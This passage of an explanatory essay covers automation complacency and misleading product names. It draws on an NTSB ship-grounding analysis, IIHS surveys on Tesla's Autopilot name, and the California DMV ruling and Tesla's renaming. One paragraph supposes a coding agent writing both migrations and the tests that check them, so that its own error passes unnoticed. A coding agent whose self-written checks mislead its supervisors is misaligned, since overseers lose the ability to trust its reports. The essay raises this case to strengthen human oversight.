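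The NTSB calls the officers' dependence on the loud alarm a primary/backup inversion, a term from Wiener and Curry (1980). The letters on the receiver's display were the primary signs of its condition, and the alarm was a backup. The alarm had usually sounded when the GPS became unreliable, which may have led the officers to depend on it instead of watching the display. Three years of reliable service may also have convinced them that they no longer needed a second source.

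Drivers also miss small signs of a mode change, according to *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation. In one experiment, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes. A dashboard icon turned from green to grey when the car stopped steering itself. Most of the people who hadn't learned about the icons beforehand had trouble identifying when this had happened. Many of those given a short introduction got it right, but often couldn't explain why the steering was inactive.

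A coding agent's supervisor could easily repeat the officers' mistake. Suppose an engineer reads migrations only when a test fails, and the agent writes both the migrations and the tests. If the agent is wrong about what a column contains, the test may repeat the error and pass. The migration and the test would then agree for the same reason the ship's two estimates did. Counting the orders before and after a migration is a better check, provided the agent doesn't supply the count.

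### Names that suggest too much

A product's name, which the seller chooses, is often the first thing a user learns about what it can do. Tesla's Autopilot could steer and control a car's speed, but the driver still had to watch the road the whole time. IIHS wanted to know what drivers would assume from the name alone.

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports the survey in full. In 2018, IIHS telephoned 2,005 US drivers and asked each about two of five driver-assistance systems, chosen at random. The interviewers told drivers the systems' names but not the makes of car or how the systems worked. All five systems required the driver to stay attentive.

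For Autopilot, 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figure was 33% or lower for each of the other names (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist). Respondents were also more likely to consider every other behaviour in the survey safe with Autopilot, including reading and texting. Six per cent thought it would be safe to take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. About 800 people answered for each name, so chance is very unlikely to explain the hands-off gap.

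Of the five systems, only Cadillac's Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel in the right conditions, yet more people thought this was safe with Autopilot than with Super Cruise.

Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey didn't represent its owners or people who had used Autopilot, and that the company gave owners clear guidance before and during use. The objection is fair, because few of the people surveyed had any experience with such systems. Their answers show what the name suggests to people unfamiliar with the system, and owners who have read the warnings might understand it better.

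In a later survey of owners, reported in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, Super Cruise users were the most likely to think that switching the system on made an otherwise unsafe activity safe, and ProPilot users were the least likely. IIHS still thinks that the name Autopilot implies too much, but it also points to the systems' design and marketing. Television advertisements for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song. Most owners of Super Cruise and Autopilot were men, which may also have affected the answers. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of a system's name on owners from the effects of its design, its marketing and who owns it.

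The experiment with "AutonoDrive" and "DriveAssist" is better evidence that presentation affects behaviour, because everyone in it used the same system. But the two groups also received different descriptions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the name. Crash reports are weaker evidence still. IIHS cites a fatal crash in Florida in March 2019 in which Autopilot was on and the car didn't detect the driver's hands on the wheel. That is consistent with too much trust, but we can't tell whether the trust came from the name, months of uneventful driving or something else.

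California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a claim that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV didn't need to prove that the names had caused a crash. A judge agreed with the DMV after a five-day hearing in July 2025. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), the ruling described Tesla's choice of names as part of a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

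The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings in December but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before its licence to sell cars would be at risk.

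Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping the word "Autopilot" from its California marketing, the DMV announced on 17 February in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The company had already changed the name of its other system to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". But Tesla has also sued the DMV to overturn the ruling, which it says unfairly portrays the company as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

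Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reports that Tesla went further in Europe, renaming the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in October after Germany called the old name misleading. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes the change as an attempt to help win approval for the system. The US name is still "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", so American and European drivers get different first impressions of what Tesla sells as one product.

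The words "Supervised" and "Assisted" make it clearer that the driver is responsible, but not when the system is likely to need help. A name can avoid giving a false impression, but it is too short to list those conditions, so they have to go somewhere such as the manual or a display in the car. The same applies to a software team that calls its coding agent "the migration bot" when the agent is reliable only at adding columns. A new engineer will probably hear the nickname before seeing the written rules.
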